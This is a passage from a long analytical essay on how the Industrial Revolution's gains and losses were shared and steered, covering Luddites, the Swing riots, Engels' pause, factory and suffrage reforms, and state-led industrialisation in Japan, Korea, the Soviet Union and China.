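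That alone can't explain why China, with an enormous market, industrialised so much later. In later work with the economic historian Avner Greif, Desmet and Parente point to competition between cities. Suppose guild members earn 10 each by hand and would earn 7 if their town adopted machines. With no rival nearby, they block the machines. If a neighbouring town adopts them and takes a share *s* of the guild's customers, members who still block the machines earn 10(1 − *s*), which is less than 7 once *s* passes 30%. Better roads and canals raise *s*. English towns stood close together and competed hard, while Chinese guilds had fewer rivals within reach. Frey and Rahbari note that Chinese workers were still smashing imported sewing machines in the late nineteenth century.

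This makes the British state's choice look less free than Frey's account does. If towns are already undercutting one another, a government that stops protecting guilds is mostly accepting a change that competition has begun. Frey thinks rivalry between countries had a similar effect, making governments more permissive. The British government could still have banned machines across the whole country, which no guild could do. Britain would have lost sales abroad, and the ban would probably have delayed industrialisation by decades.

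### The Luddites

Workers repeatedly petitioned Parliament to ban machines, and when the petitions failed, some of them broke the machines. Between 1811 and 1816 textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England attacked frames and mills in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd.

In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), Merchant, a journalist who has written a sympathetic history of the Luddites, says that the stocking makers among them had used machines at home for generations and modified them themselves. They objected to the wide frame, on which less skilled workers quickly made flat pieces of cloth and stitched them into stockings that came apart at the seam. The new employers ignored existing laws that required a seven-year apprenticeship and set standards of quality. So the stocking makers had the law on their side, and were contesting the form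 of industrialisation and who would gain from it. Merchant's account fits them better than it fits the croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand and faced machines that really could do their job.

Parliament responded with the Frame-Breaking Act of 1812, which made frame-breaking punishable by death despite Lord Byron's opposition in the House of Lords. The government sent 12,000 troops against the rioters, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in the Peninsular War in 1808. In 1814 Parliament also repealed the apprenticeship rules. VoxEU's *Unleashing growth* observes that the guilds, which had the authorities' support, had been far more successful, with many of them keeping new technology out for much of the medieval period.

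### Captain Swing

Farm labourers came closer to stopping a machine. Threshing by hand, which separates grain from its husk, provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying these machines, often after sending a warning letter signed by the fictional "Captain Swing". More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, from arson to attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

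There had also been a poor harvest and news of revolution in France, so the machines might have been a pretext. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested this by mapping where the machines were. They searched nearly 119,000 newspaper issues for advertisements that mentioned one, mostly for farms on sale or to let, and added machines recorded in official farming surveys. They compared the map with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one.

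Farmers who expected unrest may have avoided buying machines, which would hide some of the machines' effect on it. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict where machines were adopted. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, which grew poorly on Britain's heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to how restive their labourers were. Clay parishes were otherwise similar to other parishes in population density, occupations, poor relief and the share of land under cereals, and had been about as peaceful before 1830.

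A parish that was all clay had 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with no clay. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine caused about 6.5 riots (0.214/0.033).

That many riots per machine is implausible, because the average parish had 0.31 riots and a simple comparison with controls gives fewer than 0.4 extra riots per machine. Incomplete records probably explain most of the discrepancy. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. If the records include about 11% of machines everywhere, a difference of 0.033 recorded machines means about 0.3 real ones, and the effect falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine. This is still large, and there is good evidence that machines were a cause of the unrest.

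Machines were not enough on their own to cause riots. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half, presumably because labourers could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, on which labourers had once kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, since they couldn't use the soil method on the smaller groups.

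The army put down the rising, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, although most of the condemned were not hanged. Griffin uses archival records in *Swing, Swing redivivus, or something after Swing* to show that protests continued in some places after the trials and revived in others, but had weakened by the end of 1833.

The riots may have slowed the spread of the machines. The abstract of an earlier working paper version of Voth and Caprettini's *Rage Against the Machines* reports that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. Their 2020 article does not make this claim, so the claim needs caution. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé's *Captain Swing* (1969), the standard history, also judges the riots the most effective machine-breaking of the century. Some magistrates in Norfolk advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the government in London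 told the magistrates not to give in.

Farmers also had less to lose than mill owners by going without machines. Labour was cheap in winter, and a farmer who laid off his threshers helped to support them through the poor rate, the local tax that paid for relief. Holding back likewise meant giving up little in the cases of cloning and much of nuclear power. If the slowdown was real, the labourers did steer for a while. They could have stayed at home, and their actions would have led to fewer machines, as they wanted. Steam threshing still spread in the second half of the century.

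### Keeping the machines at home

While the British government was crushing resistance to machines at home, it was trying to keep foreigners from getting them. An Act of 1719 punished anyone who recruited skilled workers to work abroad, and let the state strip workers of their property rights if they ignored an order to come home. Later Acts banned the export of textile machinery and tools.

Britain's bans on artisans emigrating and on exporting machinery failed largely because the knowledge was in people's heads. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 without declaring his trade or carrying any drawings. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Port officials could search a crate for a spinning frame, but they could not tell a mechanic from a farmhand. By 1800 William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic,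 was building textile machines in what is now Belgium. Many British machine makers also wanted to export, and argued that the bans only encouraged foreigners to build their own machines. Parliament lifted the ban on artisans emigrating in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769, but Slater didn't have one working in America until more than twenty years later. The bans may explain some of that delay, but so may the war between the two countries and the low price of British cloth.

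### What could anyone have done in 1720?

Somebody in London in 1720 who suspected that a great change in production was coming, and wanted it to go well, could have seen several signs of it. Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of coal mines. Abraham Darby had been smelting iron with coke, made from coal, for a decade. In Derby, the Lombe brothers were building a water-powered silk mill that would employ hundreds of people under one roof. One of the brothers had secretly brought the design back from Italy.

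A clever observer might have extrapolated from these to more mills and deeper mines. Railways would have been much harder to predict, because Newcomen's engine was the size of a house and burned so much coal that it was practical mainly at a pithead. The number of horses kept rising into the twentieth century because railways and growing towns needed them for short journeys, though anyone who saw that engines would replace muscle might have expected horses to disappear. Britain did not hold a census until 1801, so no one could have checked whether employment in a trade was falling.

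A law meant to protect textile workers may have brought forward the machines that replaced them. Wool and silk weavers were losing business to printed cotton, much of it from India, and in 1719 they rioted in London and tore cotton dresses off women in the street. Parliament banned most printed cotton in 1721 to protect the weavers, but it exempted fustian, a mixture of linen and cotton made in Lancashire. Some economic historians think this protection helped the Lancashire cotton industry to grow. Two generations later, that industry was the first to mechanise.

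The observer might have been able to change the order in which inventions came through a parliamentary prize. In 1714 Parliament had offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude, and John Harrison's clocks eventually earned most of the money. It could have offered another prize for a lamp that would not ignite the gas in coal mines, since explosions were already killing miners. Nobody produced a good one until about 1815, when three inventors did so almost together. Even an earlier lamp might have saved fewer lives than the observer hoped, because mine owners used the lamps to open seams that had been too dangerous to work.

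It would have been safer to help people who lost their work, whatever the cause. England already had a system of poor relief, but since 1662 the law had tied it to a person's home parish, so labourers who left to look for work risked being sent back if they needed help. That rule could have been changed without forecasting anything about steam. The change would have made it easier for farm labourers to move to the towns, and Caprettini and Voth's results suggest that this kept machines from causing riots. But only Parliament could change the rule, and the landowners who dominated Parliament had little wish to pay for other parishes' poor.

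## Who decided how the gains and losses of industrialisation were shared?

In *Engels' pause*, Robert Allen (2009) estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. He named this period Engels' pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of England's factory towns in 1845.

Wages therefore fell by about 23% relative to output (1.12/1.46 ≈ 0.77). If a worker in 1780 produced 100 and earned 60, a worker in 1840 produced 146 and earned 67, or 46% of the total. Over the next sixty years real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%, which would bring the worker's share back up to 54%. The change around the 1840s may have come from the economy itself, or from workers beginning to win laws, votes and unions.

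### Who paid for the machines?

Allen thinks the economy determined how the gains and losses were shared. In his model, machines and workers are poor substitutes for each other. Suppose a town has 100 looms, each needing one weaver, and a new technique lets one weaver mind two looms. The town now has twice as many weavers as it needs. They compete for jobs, so pay stays low and the owners keep most of the gain until somebody builds another 100 looms.

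Building looms takes savings, and household budgets suggest that workers on average had none. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20% of their profits and landowners about 14% of their rents. In the late eighteenth century, profits and rents each made up roughly a fifth of national income, so the country saved about 6.7% of its income (0.196 × 0.2 + 0.138 × 0.2). By the middle of the nineteenth century, profits had risen to about two fifths and rents had fallen to about a tenth, so at the same saving rates the country saved 9.2%. The extra investment eventually gave Britain enough machines and buildings for its workforce, and wages began to rise with output. Population growth had made the capital shortage worse, and when Allen ran the model without it, the pause in wage growth disappeared.

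Allen's model has no unions, votes or factory laws, yet it reproduces the timing of the change. If Allen is right, nobody decided how the gains were shared, and higher wages before 1840 would have used up the savings that later made higher wages possible.

But the model can't rule out a role for power, because it assumes that competition sets wages. Allen also estimated how poorly machines substitute for workers partly from how income was divided in 1770 and 1860. If employers' share grew between those years because the law weakened their workers, the model would attribute that growth to technology. The savings didn't have to come from profits, either. Landowners spent about 86% of their rents, and Parliament could have taxed some of that to build the houses and sewers that growing towns needed. Parliament was never likely to do this because landowners dominated it, which is an explanation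 based on power.

### How big was the pause?

Historians disagree about how far wages fell behind output. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) corrects Allen's figure for growth in output per worker from 46% to 39% and compares several estimates of real wage growth. The historian Charles Feinstein's estimate is 12%, which rises to 18% with Allen's cost-of-living index. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35%, and Gregory Clark estimates 46.5%.

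| Wage estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Change relative to output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | −19% |
| Allen | 18% | −15% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | −3% |
| Clark | 46.5% | +5% |

Clark's figures show no pause over the period as a whole. But Allen rejects Clark's price index, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher estimates. So wages probably did lag, though by less than the famous figures suggest.

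Crafts also doubts that employers took the difference. Suppose a weaver earns ten shillings a week and the price of cloth falls from a shilling a yard to sixpence, while the price of bread stays the same. The employer now has to sell 20 yards instead of 10 to pay the weaver, but the weaver can't buy any more bread. Much of the gain has gone to whoever buys the cloth, and many of Britain's customers were abroad. When Crafts measures wages against the prices of what Britain produced, labour's share of national income rises slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. The share of profits also rose, from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but most of that increase came out of landowners' rents.

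Population growth also sped up, from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year in the following half-century. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), Crafts calculates that this increase would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier times, and suggests that slow wage growth may therefore count as a good outcome.

In 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid technological change, took up this research in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, a polemic against people who cite Engels' pause as a warning about AI. ITIF attributes low wages to war debts, bad harvests and slow productivity growth, and argues that competition forced firms with new machines to cut their prices. These are reasonable points, and the last fits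 Crafts's account of cheap cloth. But the article leaves out his finding that wages lagged behind output per worker, which ITIF (2020) had reported. It also claims that there wasn't enough new output for workers or owners to capture, which is hard to reconcile with the near-doubling of the profit share in Crafts's figures.

### Demand and power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that two conditions decide whether workers gain from new technology: it must raise the value of an additional worker to an employer, and workers must have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain.

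The value of an additional worker can fall even as output per worker rises. Suppose ten weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, and an eleventh would add another ten. A new factory makes 200 pieces a week with four people minding the machines. Output per worker has risen from 10 pieces to 50, but a fifth person would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one. Workers can still gain if the technology creates new tasks for them, or if cheaper cloth raises demand for labour elsewhere.

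Cotton workers experienced both gains and losses. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and about 300 hours by 1795. Machines couldn't yet weave all that yarn well, so hand-loom weavers prospered and many former spinners joined them. Weavers' pay then fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, and prices didn't fall nearly enough to make up for this. By the 1830s weavers were reportedly working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

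The power loom came too late to have started the decline in weavers' pay, though Acemoglu and Johnson treat the decline mainly as a case of machines replacing workers. Rates for weaving muslin in Bolton were already falling soon after 1800, when nearly everyone still wove by hand. Even in 1813 Britain had only 2,400 power looms and more than 200,000 hand-loom weavers. Because the trade was quick to learn and cheap to enter, the number of weavers kept rising, from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, while their pay fell. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall in pay. Power looms, which numbered at least 100,000 by 1833, then ended any chance of recovery.

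The weavers had few alternatives. Cotton factories expanded too slowly to employ them all and mostly preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Some weavers refused factory discipline even when the factory paid better. They could not get help from Parliament either. In 1808 a minister introduced a bill for a minimum wage in cotton weaving, then withdrew it when the House of Commons objected. A minimum wage would have helped those who kept their work but would also have given merchants a reason to buy power looms sooner.

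David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying that he had changed his mind. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) attributes this to his seeing the weavers' ruin at first hand. In their paper, Acemoglu and Johnson call that influence likely, since he sat on a committee that investigated poverty, but they acknowledge that nobody has found the moment when he changed his view.

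### What happened after 1840?

Technology did become better for workers. When George Stephenson's *Rocket* won the locomotive trials at Rainhill in 1829, about 30,000 people worked in long-distance coaching. The railways destroyed most of those jobs, but within a few decades they employed several hundred thousand people and created demand for iron, coal and engineers. Acemoglu and Johnson also credit American machine tools, which made less skilled workers more productive.

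The evidence for their second condition is weaker, because wages began to recover before workers had much power. According to Allen, real wages grew by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860 while output per worker grew by 1.12%, so most of the gap in growth rates had already closed. During those years, no more than about a fifth of men could vote, and a worker who left a job early could go to prison.

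From 1860 to 1900 real wages grew 1.61% a year, while output per worker grew 1.03%. Over the forty years wages rose 89% and output per worker rose 51%, which left workers about a quarter better off than if wages had only kept pace with output. Unions and votes may explain part of that difference. Cheap American grain may also have contributed by making wages go further, although Allen doubts that it was decisive. Acemoglu and Johnson describe the reforms well but don't measure how much each one contributed.

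### Unions, factory children and the ten-hour day

The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to join together to ask for higher pay or shorter hours. Francis Place, a London tailor, and Joseph Hume, a radical member of Parliament, got them repealed in 1824. Place expected unions to fade away once they were legal. Instead, workers held a wave of strikes, and in 1825 Parliament passed a new Act that allowed unions but made it easy to prosecute strikers. Repeal owed more to skilful lobbying than to rising productivity, and it did little to raise wages at first. Hand-loom weavers could now combine legally, but their pay kept falling because a union has little bargaining power in a trade that anyone can enter.

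The first factory laws covered children. An Act of 1819 limited their hours in cotton mills but left enforcement to local magistrates, some of whom owned mills. Committees of mill workers in Lancashire and Yorkshire then campaigned for a ten-hour day, with help from Tories such as Lord Ashley. The government instead passed the narrower Factory Act of 1833, which banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week. It also created four inspectors to cover about 3,000 mills. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution*, argues that governments now have tools for influencing technology that they lacked in the early nineteenth century, and these inspectors were among the first such tools.

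The share of young children among cotton workers fell sharply within a few years, although some children lied about their age. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argues that child labour was already declining as machines improved and families earned more, and that the law only sped up the decline. But in 1844 Parliament let mills hire eight-year-olds for half the day, and the share of children gradually rose again, even though productivity was rising throughout. Mill owners evidently still wanted to employ young children when the law allowed it.

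The campaigners got their ten-hour day in 1847, for women and for workers under 18. Parliament left men out because most members thought adult men should make their own contracts. But many mills couldn't run without the women and children, so men's hours often fell too. The Act passed partly because landowners were angry with manufacturers, who had just won the repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept grain prices high. Mill owners evaded the Act by working people in relays, until an 1850 Act fixed the mills' opening hours but made the working day slightly longer.

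The economist Nassau Senior warned in 1837 that a mill made its whole net profit in the last hour of the day, so a law limiting the working day to ten hours would ruin the industry. He was wrong, and the cotton industry kept growing for decades.

Unions and legislation seem to have done more than rising productivity to shorten the working day. Productivity might have shortened it eventually, since richer people tend to want more leisure, but if it were the main cause, the most productive industries should have had the shortest hours. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, the standard week in the later nineteenth century was 54 hours for builders and engineers, 56.5 in textiles and 72 on the railways. Engineers had strong unions and had struck for a nine-hour day, while textile workers had the Factory Acts. For most of the period, railway workers had neither strong unions nor similar legal protection,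 even though they worked in the country's most modern industry. Some of them spent part of the day waiting for trains, but that hardly explains why their week was 18 hours longer than the engineers'.

### Votes, strikes and schools

The Reform Act of 1832 raised the share of men who could vote from under 10% to about 18%. Most of the new voters were middle class, and Parliament soon legislated as they wanted. In 1834, a year after protecting factory children, it passed a Poor Law meant to make people enter a harsh workhouse to get relief.

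Workers responded with Chartism, a movement for votes for all men, secret ballots and paid members of Parliament. More than three million people signed its petitions, but Parliament rejected every one, and the movement collapsed in the late 1840s. A new campaign in the 1860s included riots in Hyde Park. The Reform Act of 1867 followed, doubling the electorate, and by 1884 about two thirds of men had the vote. Conservative politicians supported some of these reforms because they feared something worse. Rising productivity cannot explain the reforms well, although it had crowded workers into towns, where they could organise.

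The best evidence that the vote affected wages is indirect. Under the Master and Servant laws, a worker who broke a contract committed a crime, while an employer usually faced only a civil claim. By the 1870s both parties wanted working-class votes. A Liberal government gave unions full legal status in 1871, and a Conservative one abolished the criminal penalties and legalised peaceful picketing in 1875. In a 2013 paper, the economists Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that wages rose more after the penalties ended in counties where employers had prosecuted more workers. Employers had prosecuted most when business was good, which is when workers would otherwise have left for better pay. So the law had been holding wages down, and higher productivity alone would not have freed those workers to leave.

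Voters didn't always want what reformers expected. Jonathan Chapman, who studied spending by British town councils, found that poorer voters often opposed expensive public works, presumably because they could least afford the taxes.

Unions can't explain most of the rise in wages, since only about one worker in 20 belonged to a union in the late 1880s. Wages also rose for farm labourers and domestic servants, who had weak unions or none. Unions had more effect on hours and conditions in the trades where they were strong, and they helped found the Labour Party, which later pressed for laws that covered everyone.

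Schooling had the widest support. Religious groups wanted children to read the Bible, manufacturers worried about competition from better-educated Prussians and Americans, and some politicians thought the people who gained the vote in 1867 needed to be able to read. An Act of 1870 set up school boards to fill the gaps left by church schools, and schooling became compulsory in 1880 and mostly free in 1891. But by 1870 about three quarters of brides and grooms could already sign their names, so the law completed a change that parents and churches had begun. Its separate effect on wages is hard to identify. Employers needed more clerks and technicians as industry changed, so schooling was the reform that rising productivity was most likely to bring about anyway. Even so, Prussia had made schooling compulsory long before it had many factories.

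### Other industrial countries

Growth alone does not seem to have produced these reforms, because countries passed them at different stages of industrialisation. Belgium was the first country on the Continent to industrialise, but it had no general law against employing young children in factories until 1889, 56 years after Britain's. Fewer than one Belgian man in ten could vote at the time, and Parliament acted only after violent strikes in 1886. Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimate that full-time workers in 1870 worked about 57 hours a week in Britain and 72 in Belgium.

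In Germany, Chancellor Otto von Bismarck banned socialist organisations in 1878, then introduced insurance against sickness, accidents and old age between 1883 and 1889, long before Britain had a national system. He hoped to win workers away from socialism. He failed, and the socialists got more votes than any other party in 1890, but workers kept the insurance.

In the United States most white men could vote before industrialisation began, but the vote alone was not enough to secure protective laws. The Supreme Court struck down New York's limit on bakers' hours in 1905 and a federal child labour law in 1918. American workers still earned more than Europeans, because land was plentiful and labour scarce.

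Real wages rose in all four countries in the later nineteenth century, under very different governments. This supports Allen's view that long-run wages depend mostly on growth. But the countries differed by decades in when they took children out of factories, shortened the working week or insured people against injury. Those differences follow politics much more closely than productivity, and they would have mattered a great deal to young children even if average wages had been the same everywhere.

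### Does society protect itself?

The economic historian Karl Polanyi thought that such laws were bound to come in some form. In *The Great Transformation* (1944) he argued that markets treat labour, land and money as goods for sale, although nobody produces them for that purpose. Because labour is people's lives, he thought that leaving it entirely to the market would destroy them, so every expansion of the market provokes a countermovement to protect them. He called this pattern the double movement. His evidence was that governments of very different kinds, including Bismarck's and those of Victorian Liberals, passed similar laws on factories and accidents without a shared plan.

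Polanyi was right that protection came almost everywhere, which suggests that reform was close to inevitable. But "society" is a vague name for the people who brought it about. In Britain they included mill workers, resentful Tory landowners and politicians looking for votes, and in Germany a chancellor who wanted to defeat the socialists. A countermovement can also be cruel, and Polanyi counted fascism as one response to the failure of markets. He predicts that people will demand protection, but says little about when they will get it or what kind it will be.

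The delay matters because people have to live through it. David Manheim, who writes about risks from AI, argues in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* that large technological changes often brought good results only after generations of harm. He estimates that the harm lasted about ten thousand years for farming and closer to a hundred for industrialisation. He makes exceptions for vaccines and sanitation, which helped people almost at once. He also tried to test the pattern on a longer list of technologies, but he got both the list and the case against each technology from ChatGPT, using what he admits was a leading question. His main evidence is therefore still farming and industrialisation.

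His claim that industrialisation harmed the vast majority of those immediately affected goes too far. Average real wages rose slowly even though a growing population might have pushed them down, and millions of people could buy cheaper clothes. The evidence on health, which wage figures leave out, supports him better. In Birmingham, annual deaths rose from 14.6 per thousand people in 1831 to 27.2 in 1841, and in the new manufacturing towns half of all children died before they were five. He is also right that later prosperity did nothing for the people harmed earlier. Wages in general began to catch up only around 1840, when a weaver who was 20 in 1800 would have been 60.

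Some of that harm was avoidable, perhaps at a cost Britain could afford. In 1820, restoring 240,000 weavers to their 1806 pay would have cost about £7.3 million a year. That was roughly 2.5% of national income, or about as much as parishes in England and Wales already spent on poor relief. A permanent subsidy would have attracted still more people into weaving, so paying weavers to retrain or move would have been better. Parliament did neither. It rejected another bill to regulate weavers' wages in 1835, and a royal commission reported in 1841 that weavers should leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

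## Have governments redirected an economy on purpose?

Nobody in Britain planned the Industrial Revolution. Countries that industrialised later had Britain's example, and several of their governments tried to bring about the same change on purpose. They steered it only if they had a real alternative, affected the outcome, and got a result close to what they intended. The harm they did also matters, because a government can get the factories it wanted and ruin millions of lives in the process.

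### Japan translates the Industrial Revolution

In 1868 rival nobles overthrew the Tokugawa shogunate and began to rule Japan in the name of Emperor Meiji. Their founding declaration promised to seek knowledge throughout the world to strengthen imperial rule. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, argue that the government's most distinctive policy was to get that knowledge translated.

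Researchers searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84% of the technical books available in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese also lacked words for things like the steam engine, and readers would have struggled if each translator had invented their own. The shogunate had set up an Institute of Barbarian Books in the 1850s to produce dictionaries. Its translators built new words from Chinese characters that educated Japanese people knew, so a telegraph became *denshin*, "electric message".

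Private publishers in Japan had little reason to pay for technical translations, since a competitor could paraphrase them. At least 74% of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government. The number of technical books in the country's national library rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890.

Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883. Their share then rose until 1896 and stayed at more than twice its earlier level. The timing fits the translations better than it fits free trade, which Japan had adopted 25 years before the rise began, or the government's other big reforms, most of which it had finished by 1875.

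If books were the cause, the industries with the most to learn from them should have grown fastest. Juhász and colleagues measured how much each industry had to learn by comparing the words in its English technical manuals with those in British patents from 1780 to 1852. For example, imagine that the patents contain "spindle" three times, "engine" four times and "billet" never. A spinning manual contains them four, three and zero times, and a charcoal manual zero, one and seven times. The usual measure of similarity multiplies the two counts for each word, adds up the results and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The spinning manual scores 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96 and the charcoal manual 4/(5 × 7.07) = 0.11. Real scores were much lower, from about 0.15 for textile yarn to less than 0.01 for lead.

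Between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher. This relationship appeared only from about 1890, once the books existed, and was absent in the rest of Asia and in other poor regions.

That is good evidence that technical knowledge mattered, but the comparison with Europe is weaker than Juhász and colleagues suggest. Their coefficients add up to less than one percentage point a year for the same difference in score in countries that spoke the four main technical languages. Japan had more catching up to do, which may explain some of the difference. But its government had also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers and made elementary school compulsory, so people there had unusual help in using the books.

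Japan paid for all this largely with a land tax introduced in 1873. By 1884 Japan was raising eight times as much tax per person as China. Farmers bore most of the burden, and after revolts in 1876 the government cut the rate from 3% of land value to 2.5%.

Fear of foreign powers was a large part of the motive. Japanese reformers had watched Britain defeat China in the First Opium War, and American warships had forced Japan to open its ports. This is another example of Dafoe's mechanism, but the threat did not determine the response. China faced the same powers but had few technical books in 1910. Japan's rulers had alternatives, and they got roughly the industrial economy they wanted, probably sooner than they would have without the translations.

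### Shipyards before comparative advantage

South Korea's government also industrialised out of fear. In 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support. South Korea had no arms industry to match North Korea's large one. In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee launched a drive to build up six industries that could supply an arms industry: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals.

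Foreign lenders had already turned down similar plans. The World Bank helped block a steel mill in 1969, concluding that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". Park's government gave the chosen industries tax breaks, exemptions from import duties, and loans at interest rates about five percentage points below normal. After the head of his intelligence service assassinated him in 1979, his successors withdrew most of this support.

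Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, used those two dates to estimate the drive's effect. He compared the chosen industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. The two groups had grown at similar rates before 1973, and he assumed they would have kept doing so without the drive. If, for example, the chosen industries' output rose from 100 to 500 while other industries' rose from 100 to 220, he would estimate that the chosen industries' output was 127% higher than it would have been without the drive (500/220 ≈ 2.27).

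His actual estimate is 128%. Output per worker in the chosen industries rose by 17.2% relative to the others, and their prices fell by almost 10%. The gap in output persisted after the support ended. Industries that bought steel, chemicals and other products from the favoured ones also grew faster, but their suppliers gained little. Heavy industry made up half of manufactured exports by 1983, three years later than the government had planned. Korea was also more likely to become a successful exporter of these goods than other countries at a similar level of development, so the shift wasn't just a stage that every growing economy went through.

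Lane says he measured neither the cost of the drive nor its effect on the whole economy. Suppose a loan earns 8% in a shipyard but would have earned 12% in a clothing factory. The shipyard grows, so the drive looks successful when industries are compared, but the country is poorer than if the factory had received the loan. Investment in the other industries didn't fall during the drive, which is reassuring, but it might have risen faster if half of all domestic credit had not gone to loans that served government policy.

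As an example of deliberate steering, though, this is one of the clearest in the record. Park could have kept the earlier policy of supporting exporters in every industry. Instead, he chose to build up heavy industry against lenders' advice, and he succeeded. He needed little consent from Koreans because he had made himself close to a dictator in late 1972, and workers had few legal ways to object to the burden they bore.

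### The plans that killed people

Joseph Stalin wanted the Soviet Union to overtake the capitalist countries in industrial output per head as fast as possible. From 1928 his government set high production targets for industry and forced peasants onto collective farms. By 1940 about 30% of the labour force had moved out of agriculture, a very fast shift. The famine of 1932–33, which followed collectivisation and the seizure of grain, killed at least five million people.

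Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2014), in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, used a model of an economy with farms and factories to examine whether industrialising so quickly required any of this. They first asked why so few Russians worked in industry under the tsars. In a frictionless market, workers would move from farms to factories until another move gained nothing. If they stop earlier, there are three possible obstacles. Shoppers may be unable to buy what they want at the listed prices, employers may pay workers less than they add to output, or factory wages may be higher than farm wages because something stops people from moving.

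Judging by the data, it was mainly employers who kept peasants from moving into industry. Factory workers produced far more than they earned, as one would expect if cartels were restricting output to keep prices high. Cartels dominated iron, steel, oil and coal, and nobody could register a joint-stock company without the tsar's permission. The gap between urban and rural wages was small by comparison, which counts against the popular view that village communes kept peasants on the land.

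Soviet planners broke this monopoly restriction by ordering factories to produce more, but productivity in both farming and industry fell below its pre-war trend. To separate the two effects, Cheremukhin and colleagues modeled an economy without the monopoly restriction but with the other obstacles at their 1913 levels. In the model, manufacturing output was at least a third higher than the Soviet Union achieved, farm output was a quarter higher than in the famine years, and even more people moved into industry.

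No tsar was likely to abolish every cartel, so the comparison is with an ideal policy rather than with what Russia would have done without the Bolsheviks. The comparison also depends on treating a gap between wages and output as monopoly power. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), Robert Allen judges Soviet planning more favourably because he thinks it sped up growth. But he too concludes that collectivisation added little, and that the country could have industrialised nearly as fast while leaving peasants free to sell their grain. Stalin did steer the Soviet economy into heavy industry, but it seems he could have done so without the mass deaths.

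China's Great Leap Forward began with a similar ambition. In 1957 Mao Zedong said that China would overtake Britain in steel within 15 years, and in 1958 his government set out to double steel output within a year. Tens of millions of people left the fields to make steel in small backyard furnaces, some melting down their own cooking pots, and much of the metal was useless. The government also merged farms into huge communes. Grain output fell from about 200 million tonnes in 1958 to about 144 million in 1960. Most estimates of the death toll lie between 15 and 45 million.

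In a 2015 paper, the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared report that China produced enough food in 1959 to prevent mass starvation, and that more people died in the regions that produced more food per head. They blame the state's grain quotas, which were based on normal harvests and didn't fall when harvests did. Suppose two villages each need 250 tonnes to live on. One normally harvests 400 tonnes and the other 300, so officials set their quotas at 150 and 50. If both harvests fall by a fifth, the first village grows 320 tonnes and keeps 170 after meeting its quota, while the second grows 240 and keeps 190. Both villages go hungry, and the one that grew more has less to eat, although together they grew 560 tonnes and needed only 500.

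An accurate report could have led the government to cut the quotas. But local officials had competed to announce record harvests, and in 1959 Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Leap. The power that let Mao redirect the whole economy also let him stop people from telling him that it had gone wrong. The state went on to export about four million tonnes of grain that year. Mao certainly had an alternative and certainly changed the outcome, but the result was close to the opposite of what he wanted.

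### What a blockade did by accident

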